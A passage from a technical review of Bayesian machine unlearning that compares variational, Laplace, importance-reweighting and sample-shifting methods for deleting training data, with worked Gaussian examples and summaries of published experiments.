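Nguyen and colleagues expected more flexible distributions to improve the Fashion-MNIST results as well. In the reviews that the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, one reviewer found no experiment supporting this claim and pointed out that a test was feasible, because other researchers had already trained a flow over all the weights of a small image network in 2017. The same reviewer called the difficulties with simple Gaussians "worrisome" and noted that retraining the models took little enough computation to be practical.

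The paper has partial evidence for the claim. Replacing the independent Gaussians with a single Gaussian that included correlations between the 650 weights improved both methods relative to doing nothing. The single Gaussian needs about 211,000 variances and covariances instead of 650 variances, and that number grows with the square of the number of weights. It remains open whether a flow over the weights of a large network would make deletion accurate.

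The other defence is that most deletions are small and real datasets are redundant, so the posterior should not have to move far. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the crescents by deleting progressively more informative groups. They measured how much each group had reduced the entropy, or spread, of the parameter distribution:

| Forget set | Reduction in entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random points | 0.27 | Both methods did reasonably well |
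| 30 neighbouring yellow points | 1.59 | The upper bound failed at λ = 0; reverse KL did well |
| 40 neighbouring yellow points | 2.06 | The same |
| All 50 yellow points | 3.86 | Neither did well; reverse KL stayed usable |

The trend supports the defence, but a small change in the posterior also makes deletion less necessary. When 20 random points were deleted, the original model's predictions were already within about 0.004 nats of the retrained model's. The upper bound with λ = 0 did worse than leaving the model unchanged, although it was still close to retraining. When all the yellow points were deleted, reverse KL remained usable because it stayed near the original posterior, but this compromised the deletion.

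A forget set can also be small but informative. A single misrecorded 10 moved the four-measurement posterior by 3.8 standard deviations. Unusual records like this leave the clearest trace in a model, so deleting them successfully makes the most difference.

*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a different approximation and found a similar dependence on size, with performance falling as the number of deleted samples rose. The method estimates the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on the retained data without using those data.

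### Laplace unlearning

Fitting a variational posterior to a large network takes a lot of computation, so Rawat and colleagues tried the Laplace approximation, which starts from an ordinary trained network. Its mean is the trained weights, and its precision is the curvature of the negative log posterior at those weights.

To delete a forget set, the method first looks for the peak of the divided distribution:

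$$\theta_u = \arg\max_\theta \big[\ln q_{\text{full}}(\theta) - \ln p(D_f \mid \theta)\big].$$

It then corrects the old precision Λ_full with the curvature of the forget set's log-likelihood at the new peak:

$$\Lambda_u = \Lambda_{\text{full}} + \nabla^2 \ln p(D_f \mid \theta)\,\Big|_{\theta = \theta_u}.$$

The second term is normally negative, so this is a subtraction. In the four-measurement example, where the Laplace approximation is exact, the search ends at 1.5 and the precision falls from 5 to 4.

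In a neural network, the curvature changes with the weights. The stored precision describes the curvature at the original weights, but the subtraction uses the curvature at θ_u. Even if both are computed exactly, their difference may not equal the curvature at the retrained weights.

The search for θ_u can also diverge, because a flexible network can drive the probability of the forget set towards zero, which makes −ln p(D_f | θ) grow without limit. Rawat and colleagues therefore put an adjustable weight on the term that keeps the network near its old weights. With any value other than 1, the method no longer targets the divided distribution.

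One experiment compared Laplace and variational unlearning on a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Both approximations used independent Gaussians for the weights. The training data were 300 noisy points from a sine wave, and the forget set was the middle 200, which left two clusters of 50 points with a wide gap between them. A network retrained on the clusters should be much less certain in the gap than the original, and its average prediction there should also change.

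Both methods were highly sensitive to their settings. With a small weight on the old posterior, the Laplace method widened the error bars in the gap and moved the average prediction slightly. The variational method moved the average more, but in one case its curve missed the second cluster of retained points. Rawat and colleagues write that this posterior "bears no similarity" to the one they wanted. The comparison uses plots, not measured divergences, so it does not show how far either method was from retraining. Deleting two-thirds of the data is also an extreme request. But scale did not cause the trouble, since the network has only about 150 weights and could be retrained in moments.

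### When division leaves no distribution

An approximate posterior can fail more completely, because division can produce something that is not a probability distribution. Suppose a model has three weights, each with a prior precision of 1.5, and the data are three equally accurate measurements of their sum. Each measurement adds a precision of 2.5 along the direction in which all three weights increase equally, so the exact posterior has a precision of 1.5 + 7.5 = 9 in that direction. Deleting two measurements removes 5 and leaves 4, the same precision that retraining would give.

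A variational fit with independent Gaussians cannot represent the correlations that the data create between the weights. It gives each weight the precision it would have if the other two were fixed, which is 4, so its precision is 4 in every direction, including the one where the exact value is 9. Subtracting 5 leaves −1. A Gaussian's density is proportional to exp(−Λx²/2), where Λ is the precision and x is the distance from the centre, so a precision of −1 gives exp(x²/2). This grows without limit, so no rescaling can make it integrate to one.

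With this target, the evidence upper bound has no minimum and keeps falling as q moves further. The cubic-curve test combined strongly related coefficients, independent Gaussians and a tightly clustered forget set, so this kind of failure may explain its divergence of 266.68 nats. Reverse KL would not reveal the problem, because a finite set of weighted draws has a mean and variance even when the distribution they are meant to represent does not exist.

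Whether division fails in this way depends on how fast the likelihood falls in its tails. With squared error and a model that is linear in its weights, the log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance, as the log of a Gaussian does, so the outcome depends on the two precisions. In logistic regression, the log-likelihood falls only in proportion to the distance. Dividing a Gaussian by this likelihood still gives a finite total, though the result can be far from the correct posterior.

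Rawat and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which unlearning from a Laplace approximation fails. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), and two observations contribute exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). The full posterior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²), and the Laplace approximation keeps only the squared term, which gives a precision of 1. Each observation added a precision of 2, so removing either one leaves an invalid precision of −1. The exact posterior after removal is still a valid distribution because the θ⁴ term controls its tails. Refitting the Laplace approximation without the observation at +1 gives a mean of about −0.90 and a precision of 8.7.

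Non-convexity causes this failure. At θ = 0, the prior contributes a precision of −3 and the two observations together contribute +4, so the total is positive. The same can happen in a network. At a minimum of the full loss, the total curvature is never negative, but the retained data's share can be negative if the minimum exists only because of the forget set. Subtracting the forget set's share then gives the correct curvature at a point that is no longer a minimum, so retraining would end somewhere else.

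Many methods use damping, which adds a positive constant to the curvature in every direction. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026), which edits networks with influence functions, adds this constant to the updated Hessian to keep it invertible and positive definite. Damping guarantees a valid Gaussian, but not the correct one. In the three-weight example, adding 2 turns −1 into 1 and makes the variance four times too large. The correct constant would be 5 in that example and 9.7 in Rawat and colleagues' example, and even then the mean would need a separate correction. Damping also shortens every step away from the current weights, so a large constant can leave much of the forget set's influence in place.

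### The same objective in image generators

Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, applied the two-term objective to much larger networks. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and its network learns to predict the noise in a corrupted image. The method trains this network to predict badly on the forget set while staying near its old weights:

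$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -(1-\gamma)\, E_f(\theta) + \gamma \sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here E_f is the weighted prediction error on the forget set, and γ sets the balance between the terms. The approximate posterior from training gives each weight i a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i. The method assumes that the weights are independent Gaussians and that deletion changes only their means.

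Keeping the variances fixed prevents the result from having a negative precision and saves computation. The error this introduces can be small. In the four-measurement example, it gives the correct mean of 1.5 and a precision of 5 instead of 4, an error of 0.01 nats. But the mean can still diverge if the first term grows faster than the penalty, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the first term is unbounded.

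The derivation has another gap. A diffusion model's likelihood can't be computed directly, so training raises a lower bound on it instead. Unlearning needs to lower the forget set's likelihood, but the loss lowers only this bound, so the likelihood itself may not fall. Choosing γ by experiment and averaging over the forget set instead of summing also lose the exact weighting that the evidence upper bound depends on.

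The experiments removed whole classes of images. In the table below, "Removed" is the drop in the number of images from the unwanted class among 5,000 generated samples. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares generated images with the retained data, and lower is better. The baseline model received one further pass of training on the retained data, while the unlearning method never used that data.

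| Class | Further training: removed | Further training: FID | Unlearning: removed | Unlearning: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 90% | 5.9 | 75% | 14.4 |
| Digit 8 | 94% | 6.2 | 69% | 38.2 |
| Automobile | 88% | 9.0 | 61% | 30.9 |
| Ship | 93% | 10.7 | 72% | 24.5 |
| Fish | 83% | 13.8 | 59% | 29.9 |
| Butcher shop | 83% | 16.8 | 67% | 24.2 |

A single pass over the retained data did better on both measures for every class. Among methods that used only the forget set, variational unlearning produced better images than three others in five of the six cases.

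Longer unlearning removed more of the class but damaged the images. For the digit 1, five passes over the forget set raised removal from 75% to 100%, but also raised the FID from 14 to 219. The effect of γ was erratic, with removal of the ship class at 75% for γ = 0.3, 57% for 0.6 and 70% for 0.8.

Panda and colleagues also removed Van Gogh's style and pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, and show sample images. This shows that the computation is feasible at that scale. None of the tests included a model retrained from scratch without the class, so they do not measure how close the method comes to retraining. The absence of the class from a model's outputs is not enough to establish this, because a retrained model and a damaged one might both produce none of it.

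### Errors over repeated deletions

Deletion requests usually arrive one after another, and each deletion starts from the result of the last. With exact posteriors, this gives the same result as deleting all the data at once, but with approximate ones, an error can grow even if every later subtraction is exact.

Take a prior of precision 1 and eight measurements that each add 1, for an exact precision of 9. Suppose training recorded 8.

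| Measurements deleted | Correct precision | Recorded precision | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no valid distribution |

The absolute error stays at 1 throughout, but the correct precision keeps shrinking, so the relative error grows. Variational unlearning also adds a new error at each step, because it approximates the result within its variational family before the next request. Rawat and colleagues warn that repeated use can propagate such errors.

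Nguyen and colleagues suggest "lazy unlearning" to prevent this. The operator keeps the original approximate posterior, pools all the forget sets so far and unlearns them in one step whenever an updated model is needed. This avoids fitting an approximation to an approximation. But the pool keeps growing, which undermines the defence that forget sets are small. The operator must also keep the deleted examples and a posterior that still contains them, which is awkward if the purpose was to comply with an erasure request.

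Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that, for some convex models, an operator who keeps the retained data can stop errors from building up over successive deletions. Their method uses Newton steps, each of which moves to where the minimum would be if the loss were exactly quadratic. Each step uses the gradient of the loss on the retained data, which reflects any error left by an earlier deletion, so the next step corrects that error. Dividing by a likelihood doesn't correct earlier errors this way because it doesn't use the retained data.

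The number of steps needed per deletion depends on what the operator may store and what the guarantee covers. Here each published model is the computed one plus random noise:

| Starting point for the next deletion | Guarantee for each published model | Guarantee for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished model without noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Published model with noise | 2 steps | 3 steps |

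The result covers deleting any fixed fraction of the dataset, one example at a time, and requires a strongly convex loss. For a given accuracy, a guarantee for the whole sequence of deletions needs noise that grows with the square root of their number, so 100 deletions need ten times as much noise as a single release.

No comparable theorem covers ordinary neural networks, and the experiments on them give mixed results. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) removed CIFAR-10 images in eight rounds of 1,000. The method estimates once how a network should behave on deleted images and reuses the estimate for later requests. Accuracy on the retained images was still above 99.5% after the last round. The faster of the method's two versions took 461 seconds in total, compared with 9,854 for retraining after every request. The slower version took longer than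 retraining.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) unlearned 400 examples from a language model in five rounds of 80. In each round, the model's output on the forgotten examples overlapped with the correct answers about as much as a retrained model's did.

Plain gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, did much worse. It corresponds to the evidence upper bound without the KL term. *FIT to Forget* (2026) applied it to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over 300 requests. Afterwards, the model scored 27.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. The reference model for the retained data scored 47.3%. On grade-school mathematics problems, the unlearned model scored 0% and the reference model 27.3%. Adding ordinary training on retained data to the gradient ascent raised the final scores to 41.0% on MMLU and 20.0%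 on mathematics.

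## Can stored posterior samples be reweighted instead of redrawn?

Many of the errors in variational and Laplace unlearning come from replacing the posterior with a simple distribution. An operator can avoid this by storing samples from the full posterior, usually drawn with MCMC. When a deletion request arrives, the samples stay where they are and only their importance weights change. A sample's importance weight is its density under the distribution we want, divided by its density under the distribution it came from. By the deletion identity, the weight of sample θ_s is

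$$w_s \propto \frac{p(\theta_s \mid D_r)}{p(\theta_s \mid D)} \propto \frac{1}{p(D_f \mid \theta_s)}.$$

The missing constant cancels once we rescale the weights to sum to one. A weighted average over the samples then estimates any average over the retrained posterior, such as a prediction. The calculation needs the samples and the forget set but no retained data.

Reweighting can move probability between modes, which a single Gaussian can't do. Suppose an operator has 100 samples from the two-valley posterior, 90 on the right and 10 on the left. The forget set is nine times as likely on the right, so each left-hand sample gets nine times the weight of a right-hand one. Both groups then have a total weight of 90, which restores the even split. This works only if some of the stored samples are in the left-hand valley.

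### Effective sample size

The restored split is less precise than 100 fresh samples would make it, because half of the result rests on ten samples. The effective sample size measures this loss. With weights rescaled to add up to one, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_s w_s^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. Here it is 36. The number of samples in the left-hand valley would typically vary by about three between sets of 100 samples, so its estimated share would range from about 40% to 57%.

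As the number of samples S grows, the usable fraction ESS/S approaches $e^{-D_2}$, where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2 from the retrained posterior to the full one. In the two-valley example, D₂ is 1.02, which gives a usable fraction of 36%. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) proves that an equivalent quantity, based on the chi-squared divergence, appears in both the sufficient and the necessary number of samples to estimate bounded quantities.

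We can calculate this fraction exactly for Gaussians. Let the full posterior of one parameter have precision Λ, let the forget set supply a share f of it, and suppose that deletion leaves the mean unchanged. At a distance x from the mean, the weight is proportional to exp(fΛx²/2). Squaring it and multiplying by the full posterior's density gives a term proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-2f)\,\Lambda x^2}{2}\right).$$

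The variance of the weights depends on the integral of this term over all x, which is finite only if f, the forget set's share of the precision, is below one half. Otherwise the variance is infinite, and the usable fraction of samples falls towards zero as the operator adds more. With several parameters, this happens if the share reaches one half in any direction.

Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia (2008), in *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators*, prove a similar rule for linear regression with unknown noise variance. The variance of the importance weights is infinite if the forget set's joint leverage is above 1/2. Joint leverage is the largest share of the data's precision that the forget set supplies in any direction. The leverages of similar examples add up. Ten identical inputs with a leverage of 0.06 each have a joint leverage of 0.6, so an operator might be able to reweight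 for any one of them but not for all ten. For the variance to be finite, the dataset must also be large enough relative to the forget set, and the deleted points must not lie too far from the fitted line.

### Why dimension matters

The weights can become useless well before the variance is infinite. Suppose the posterior has d parameters, deletion removes the same share f of the precision in every direction, and the mean moves by m standard deviations of the full posterior. The integral above then gives

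$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{S} \approx \left(\frac{\sqrt{1-2f}}{1-f}\right)^{d} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1-f}{1-2f}\,m^2\right).$$

With f = 0.1 and no shift in the mean, each parameter multiplies the usable fraction of samples by 0.9938. The loss is small for ten parameters, but with 1,000 parameters only about one sample in 500 is usable, and with 10,000 only about one in 10²⁷.

Reweighting is also easier when the mean doesn't change. If the model is correct and the prior has little influence, deleting a random tenth of the data (f = 0.1) moves the mean by an average squared distance of df/(1 − f). The table shows how this shift affects the usable fraction.

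| Parameters | Mean unchanged | Typical shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 27% |
| 100 | 54% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10⁵⁷ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 10⁵⁷⁰ |

For a neural network, d should count only the directions that the data determine, because in the other directions the posterior is close to the prior and deletion changes it little. This count can be much smaller than the number of weights, but even a few hundred is too many for a deletion of this size.

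### How many samples are enough?

The usable fraction can be too pessimistic, because a few extremely rare samples with enormous weights can dominate the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule based on the KL divergence instead:

$$S \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{retrained} \,\|\, \text{full})\big).$$

They prove that substantially more samples than this are enough for a small average error, and that with substantially fewer the estimate is likely to fail for some quantities. How many more or fewer depends on how widely the logarithm of the weight varies over the retrained posterior. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes that the theorem is more precise than the headline rule.

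The two criteria differ widely when the 10 is deleted from the four measurements. The KL divergence is 7.24 nats, so the rule's estimate is about 1,400 samples, while the effective-sample-size formula gives a usable fraction of one in 240 million. The log weight has a standard deviation of about 4.3 nats, so the required number could be anywhere from 20 to 100,000. The upper end is more realistic because only about one sample in 14,000 from the full posterior falls below the retrained mean of 1.5.

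The KL rule also covers deletions that give the weights infinite variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average error can still be moderate then. For example, removing 60% of the precision of a single Gaussian parameter without moving its mean gives weights with infinite variance, but the KL divergence is only 0.29 nats.

In high dimensions, the choice of criterion makes little practical difference. With 1,000 parameters and the typical shift in the table, the KL rule requires about 10²⁵ samples, which is far fewer than 10⁵⁷ but still impossible.

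### Diagnosing bad weights

An operator can't calculate the KL divergence without knowing the retrained posterior, so any warning has to come from the weights. The effective sample size is an obvious diagnostic, but it is never below 1. With 1,000 samples, the usable fraction it implies can't fall below one in 1,000, even if the true fraction is one in 10²⁷. The effective sample size may also be misleadingly high because the samples missed the region where the weights would be largest.

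Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result about the estimated variance. For any tolerance, the estimate will probably pass a test based on this variance by a sample size that doesn't depend on the problem, even though some problems need arbitrarily many samples. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large, but they also give a practical example. They used tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small in runs of up to a million samples, but it didn't reflect the actual error.

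They suggest checking the share of the total weight held by the largest weight, averaged over repeated sets of samples. If it is below a threshold such as 1%, the operator accepts the result. They also construct a case where this check fails, in which the samples are drawn evenly from N values and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until a sample hits that value, all the weights are equal and nothing looks wrong. A posterior mode that the stored samples missed would go unnoticed in the same way.

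The most widely used diagnostic comes from Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. It examines how quickly the largest weights thin out:

1. Take the largest weights: a fifth of the samples or three times the square root of their number, whichever is smaller. For 10,000 samples, this is 300.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these weights. Its shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is.
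3. Replace the weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. This smoothing reduces the influence of any one sample.
4. Issue a warning if the estimate of k, written k̂, exceeds 0.7, or 1 − 1/log₁₀S if that is lower. For 100 samples the limit is 0.5.

For a Gaussian posterior, k equals f, the largest share of the precision in any direction that comes from the forget set, because the chance that a weight exceeds a large value t falls roughly as $t^{-1/f}$. The variance becomes infinite at k = 0.5. Above that, the error of unsmoothed weights shrinks in proportion to $S^{k-1}$. At k = 0.7, reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,150 times as many samples, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

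In high dimensions, the estimate k̂ can usefully be high even when the true k is low. Removing a tenth of the precision in each of 10,000 directions gives k = 0.1 in theory, but with any realistic number of samples, a few will hold nearly all the weight. Vehtari and colleagues show that k̂ detects such cases, because it reflects the weights of the samples actually drawn rather than their behaviour with infinitely many samples. This is an advantage over variational unlearning, where choosing the threshold by its results required a retrained model for comparison. With reweighting, the operator can use a high k̂ as the signal to retrain, though a low k̂ does not rule out a missed mode or badly drawn samples.

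### Deleting one person's records

Statisticians developed these methods mainly for leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from a model fitted to the others. *Coherent Information Deletion* points out that this requires the same operation as unlearning. But an erasure request often covers all of one person's records, which is harder.

Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, tested reweighting on a sleep study. The data were daily reaction times from 18 people who were allowed three hours in bed per night for a week. The model gave all participants a common trend and each person an individual baseline. Standard Pareto-smoothed weights failed for all 18 people, with every k̂ above 0.7 and several above 1. The weighted samples also overestimated how well the model would predict each person's data without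 having seen that data.

The individual baselines cause the failure because almost all the information about a person's baseline comes from that person's own records, so deleting them removes most of the precision of its estimate. But a model retrained without the person doesn't need that baseline. Riha and colleagues therefore averaged the likelihood over all plausible baselines and weighted only the shared parameters. With three of their four ways of calculating this average, k̂ fell below 0.7 for all 18 people, and the predictions closely matched those from refitting the model.

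The method with the least computation used a Laplace approximation for the baseline, which is exact in this Gaussian model. It took roughly a thousand evaluations each of the model's density and gradient, compared with about ten million of each for refitting. When each person also had an individual slope, up to three of the 18 k̂ values rose above 0.7 again.

This remedy requires a model that separates personal parameters from shared ones. An ordinary neural network does not separate them, so it has no obvious set of parameters to average out.

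### The candidate-set algorithm

Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, turned reweighting into a deletion algorithm called MCU. Two of its authors had also worked on variational unlearning. MCU does most of its computation before any request arrives:

1. Draw MCMC samples from the full posterior. These form the candidate set.
2. For each candidate, store h(θ) = ln p(D | θ) + ln p(θ), which the sampler calculates anyway.
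3. When a forget set arrives, calculate g(θ) = h(θ) − ln p(D_f | θ). This equals the log density of the retrained posterior, up to a constant.
4. Either choose the candidate with the highest g as the new model, or give each candidate the weight exp(g − h), which is 1/p(D_f | θ), and use the weighted distribution or its average.

The average is a reasonable single model if the posterior has one peak. In the two-valley example, the average would be θ = 0, which lies between the valleys and has a loss of 1, even though the weights are correct.

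The weights for successive requests multiply, so deleting two batches in turn gives exactly the same weights as deleting them together. Errors therefore don't compound as they do in variational unlearning, but the effective sample size tends to fall as the share of deleted data grows. The stored samples also remain samples from the original posterior. Anyone who obtains them and ignores the weights recovers the original model, so the operator can't treat the stored set as free of the deleted data.

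Nguyen and colleagues recognise that retraining may put the model where there are few candidates. Their remedy is an enlarged candidate set, drawn from a flattened version of the posterior. They raise the posterior density to a power α between 0 and 1, which spreads the samples out, and correct for this in the weights:

$$w(\theta) \propto \exp\big(g(\theta) - \alpha h(\theta)\big).$$

For a Gaussian, setting α = 0.1 multiplies the variance by ten. In the four-measurement example, this raises the usable fraction from one in 240 million to 22%.

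Flattening also wastes samples, and the waste grows with the number of parameters. Even if nothing is deleted, undoing the flattening multiplies the usable fraction by √(α(2 − α)), or 0.44 at α = 0.1, for each parameter of a Gaussian. Whether flattening helps therefore depends on how far deletion moves the mean. The next table gives the effective sample size of 10,000 samples for a Gaussian posterior with nine parameters when deletion removes a third of the precision. These numbers match the diabetes experiment below.

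| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | No flattening | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,740 | 31 |
| 1 | 371 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 19 |

Values below 1 mean that 10,000 samples are not enough. Removing a random third of the data would typically move the mean by about 2.1 standard deviations, so flattening should help here, but it leaves only about two dozen effective samples.

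### Diabetes and phishing

In the diabetes experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used a logistic regression with nine parameters and the records of 768 women, each with eight medical measurements. They set aside 178 records for testing and deleted 200 of the remaining 590. They repeated this with 23 forget sets, chosen because removing them changed the model. The comparison method was Bayesian inference forgetting (BIF), which uses the retained data and moves the samples instead of reweighting them.

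Averaged over the 23 deletions, MCU's accuracy on the training data and the forget set was closer to the retrained model's than BIF's, especially with α = 0.1. On the test data, MCU's accuracy stayed near the retrained model's, while BIF's dropped well below it. MCU was also much faster than both BIF and retraining once the candidates existed.

The phishing experiment tested the removal of bad data. The task was to recognise fraudulent web pages, with 100,000 pages for training and 30,127 for testing. In each of 20 trials, the researchers picked a page and reversed the labels of its 200 nearest neighbours, counting the page itself. They trained a logistic regression on the corrupted data and then deleted the 200 mislabelled examples, using α = 0.01.

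With five features per page, MCU and BIF both raised the accuracy and came about equally close to retraining. With all 52 features, MCU still improved on the corrupted model, but BIF came closer to the retrained one. This may be because the weighted average rests on very few candidates when there are many parameters. By the Gaussian formula, undoing the flattening at α = 0.01 leaves about one usable sample in 18,000 with five parameters and one in 10⁴⁴ with 52.

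MCU could also identify which data were harmful. For four of the corrupted datasets, the researchers compared deleting the 200 mislabelled pages with deleting 30 random groups of 200 correctly labelled ones. Deleting the mislabelled pages raised the estimated accuracy, and deleting correct ones lowered it. To identify harmful data, the estimate only has to get the direction of the change right, which is a much weaker requirement than matching retraining.

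Both experiments compare accuracies, so they don't show whether the weighted samples match the retrained posterior. Choosing α is also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trying several values on a validation collection of forget sets and keeping the one whose results are closest to retraining, so the operator has to retrain several times before the method can replace retraining.

They limited the experiments to models of moderate dimension because MCMC has difficulty drawing good samples in high dimensions. Better samplers would not remove the limit, because the weights degenerate even when every sample is a perfect draw from the full posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used enormous computation to draw 720 samples for a neural network image classifier. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, reweighting those samples can handle a deletion of only about 6.6 nats, while deleting one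 bad measurement from the one-parameter example already requires 7.2.

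## Can posterior samples be shifted to where retraining would put them?

Reweighting fails when few stored samples lie where retraining would put the model. The alternative is to move the samples. Bayesian inference forgetting, the comparison method in the tests of MCU, moves every sample by the same amount. *Bayesian Inference Forgetting* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for both variational inference and MCMC. *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022) then developed the MCMC version.

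### One shift for every sample

MCMC gives samples from the posterior but no formula for it, so there is no stored mean or variance to edit. Fu and colleagues therefore look for a single shift δ. If every sample moves by δ, the distribution keeps its shape and changes only its location. Writing p_δ for the shifted full posterior, the best shift minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\delta \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D_r)\big).$$

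This is the deletion loss of *Coherent Information Deletion*, restricted to translations of the full posterior.

To avoid a new optimisation for every request, the method removes the forget set gradually, at least on paper. A weight τ runs from 0, where all the data count, to −1, where the forget set is gone. At each τ, the best shift minimises

$$F_\tau(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(D, \theta + \delta) - \tau \ln p(D_f \mid \theta + \delta)\big],$$

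where the average is over the full posterior. At τ = 0 the best shift is zero, because the posterior is already correct for the full data. The method calculates how fast the best shift changes there and extends that rate in a straight line to τ = −1. The rate is the MCMC influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}(D_f) = -\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 \ln p(\theta, D)\big]\Big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln p(D_f \mid \theta)\big].$$

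Each sample θ_s then becomes θ_s − 𝓘(D_f).

When we delete the 10 from the four measurements, the average gradient is 10 − 3.2 = 6.8 and the full posterior has precision 5, so the influence is 6.8/5 = 1.36. The shifted samples have a mean of 1.84 and a variance of 0.2, while retraining gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. The shift reduces the KL divergence to the retrained posterior from 5.8 nats to 0.24.

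Most of the remaining error comes from making the shift linear in τ. The best shift at each τ is 6.8τ/(5 + τ), which reaches −1.7 at τ = −1 and would put the mean exactly at 1.5. The linear shift reaches only −1.36 because it divides by the precision of the full data, 5, instead of the precision of the retained data, 4. For any Gaussian posterior, the linear shift falls short of the best shift by a fraction equal to the forget set's share of the precision, which is a fifth here.

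Deleting in small portions reduces this error because each step uses an updated gradient and curvature. Removing half the weight of the 10 and then the other half would leave the mean at 1.69 instead of 1.84. Fu and colleagues delete 64 images at a time in their neural network experiments.

### The spread does not change

Even the ideal shift of 1.7 would leave a divergence of 0.01 nats, because the variance would still be 0.2. For a Gaussian with d parameters that loses a share f of its precision in every direction, the divergence after the best shift is

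$$\frac{d}{2}\big(-\ln(1-f) - f\big),$$

or about df²/4 when f is small. The error per parameter is tiny, but it adds up.

If a model has 1,000 parameters and the forget set is a random tenth of the data, the full posterior is typically about 53 nats from the retrained one. Shifting the samples using the influence function reduces this to 3.2 nats, and the best possible shift would reduce it to 2.7. Reweighting would need about 10²⁵ samples for the same deletion. These estimates fit the phishing experiment, where the shift came closer to retraining than MCU when there were 52 features, but not when there were five.

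Shifting every sample by the same amount leaves their spread unchanged, but a model trained on less data should be less certain, as in the gap in Rawat and colleagues' sine-wave experiment. If a model's predictions are linear in its weights, the shift moves the average prediction but cannot widen the error bars. It also cannot move probability between modes, so a 90/10 split between two modes stays 90/10.

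The variational version in the 2021 paper can change the spread because the posterior's standard deviations are explicit parameters, so the same first-order step applies to them as well as to the means. In the four-measurement example, the mean again moves to 1.84, and the variance rises from 0.2 to 0.242, close to the correct 0.25. The divergence is 0.23 nats, only slightly lower than before, since most of the error is in the mean.

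### What the theorems guarantee

The 2022 theorems assume that MCMC draws exact samples from the full posterior. They also assume that the losses, averaged over the posterior, are smooth and strongly convex for shifts near zero, and that the best shift stays in this region as the forget set's weight falls.

This condition is weaker than requiring a convex loss, because averaging over the posterior can smooth out small bumps in the loss. But Fu and colleagues require it for each training example separately, and linear regression with two weights violates that. A single measurement leaves one combination of the weights undetermined, so its loss is flat in that direction. The proof only needs the total curvature to grow with the amount of data, so this is easy to fix for linear regression. A neural network's loss may still be flat or curve downward in some directions, even with all the data.

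Let n be the number of training examples and n_f the size of the forget set. Under these assumptions, the influence function differs from the best shift by an error of order (n_f/n)². The divergence after unlearning is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best shift} \,\|\, \text{retrained}) + O\!\left(\frac{n_f^4}{n^3}\right).$$

The second term vanishes as the dataset grows if the forget set stays the same size. No translation can remove the first term, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the "inherent geometric difference" between the two posteriors.

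The theorem therefore shows that the method comes close to the best translation, but does not quantify how close the best translation is to retraining. The definition of success is also loose, because an algorithm performs "ε-knowledge removal" whenever the divergence is at most ε. Even leaving the model unchanged qualifies if ε is large enough. The 2021 paper called this property "ε-certified knowledge removal", and the 2022 paper dropped "certified".

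Fu and colleagues had given more specific results in 2021 for deleting one example. For variational inference with independent Gaussians, the divergence from a retrained variational fit is at most of order 1/n², with no leftover term. This result also requires strong convexity, and it measures divergence from the retrained approximation, not the exact posterior. For MCMC, they assumed that both posteriors are Gaussian and found a leftover term that depends on how the Fisher information (the average curvature supplied by one example) differs between the old and new centres.

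Another theorem in the 2022 paper shows that the shift raises an upper bound on the error on new data by at most order √n_f/n. For 3,000 deletions from 50,000 examples, that is about 0.001 before unknown constants. A model can stay within this limit and still differ from a retrained one.

### Deleting part or all of a class

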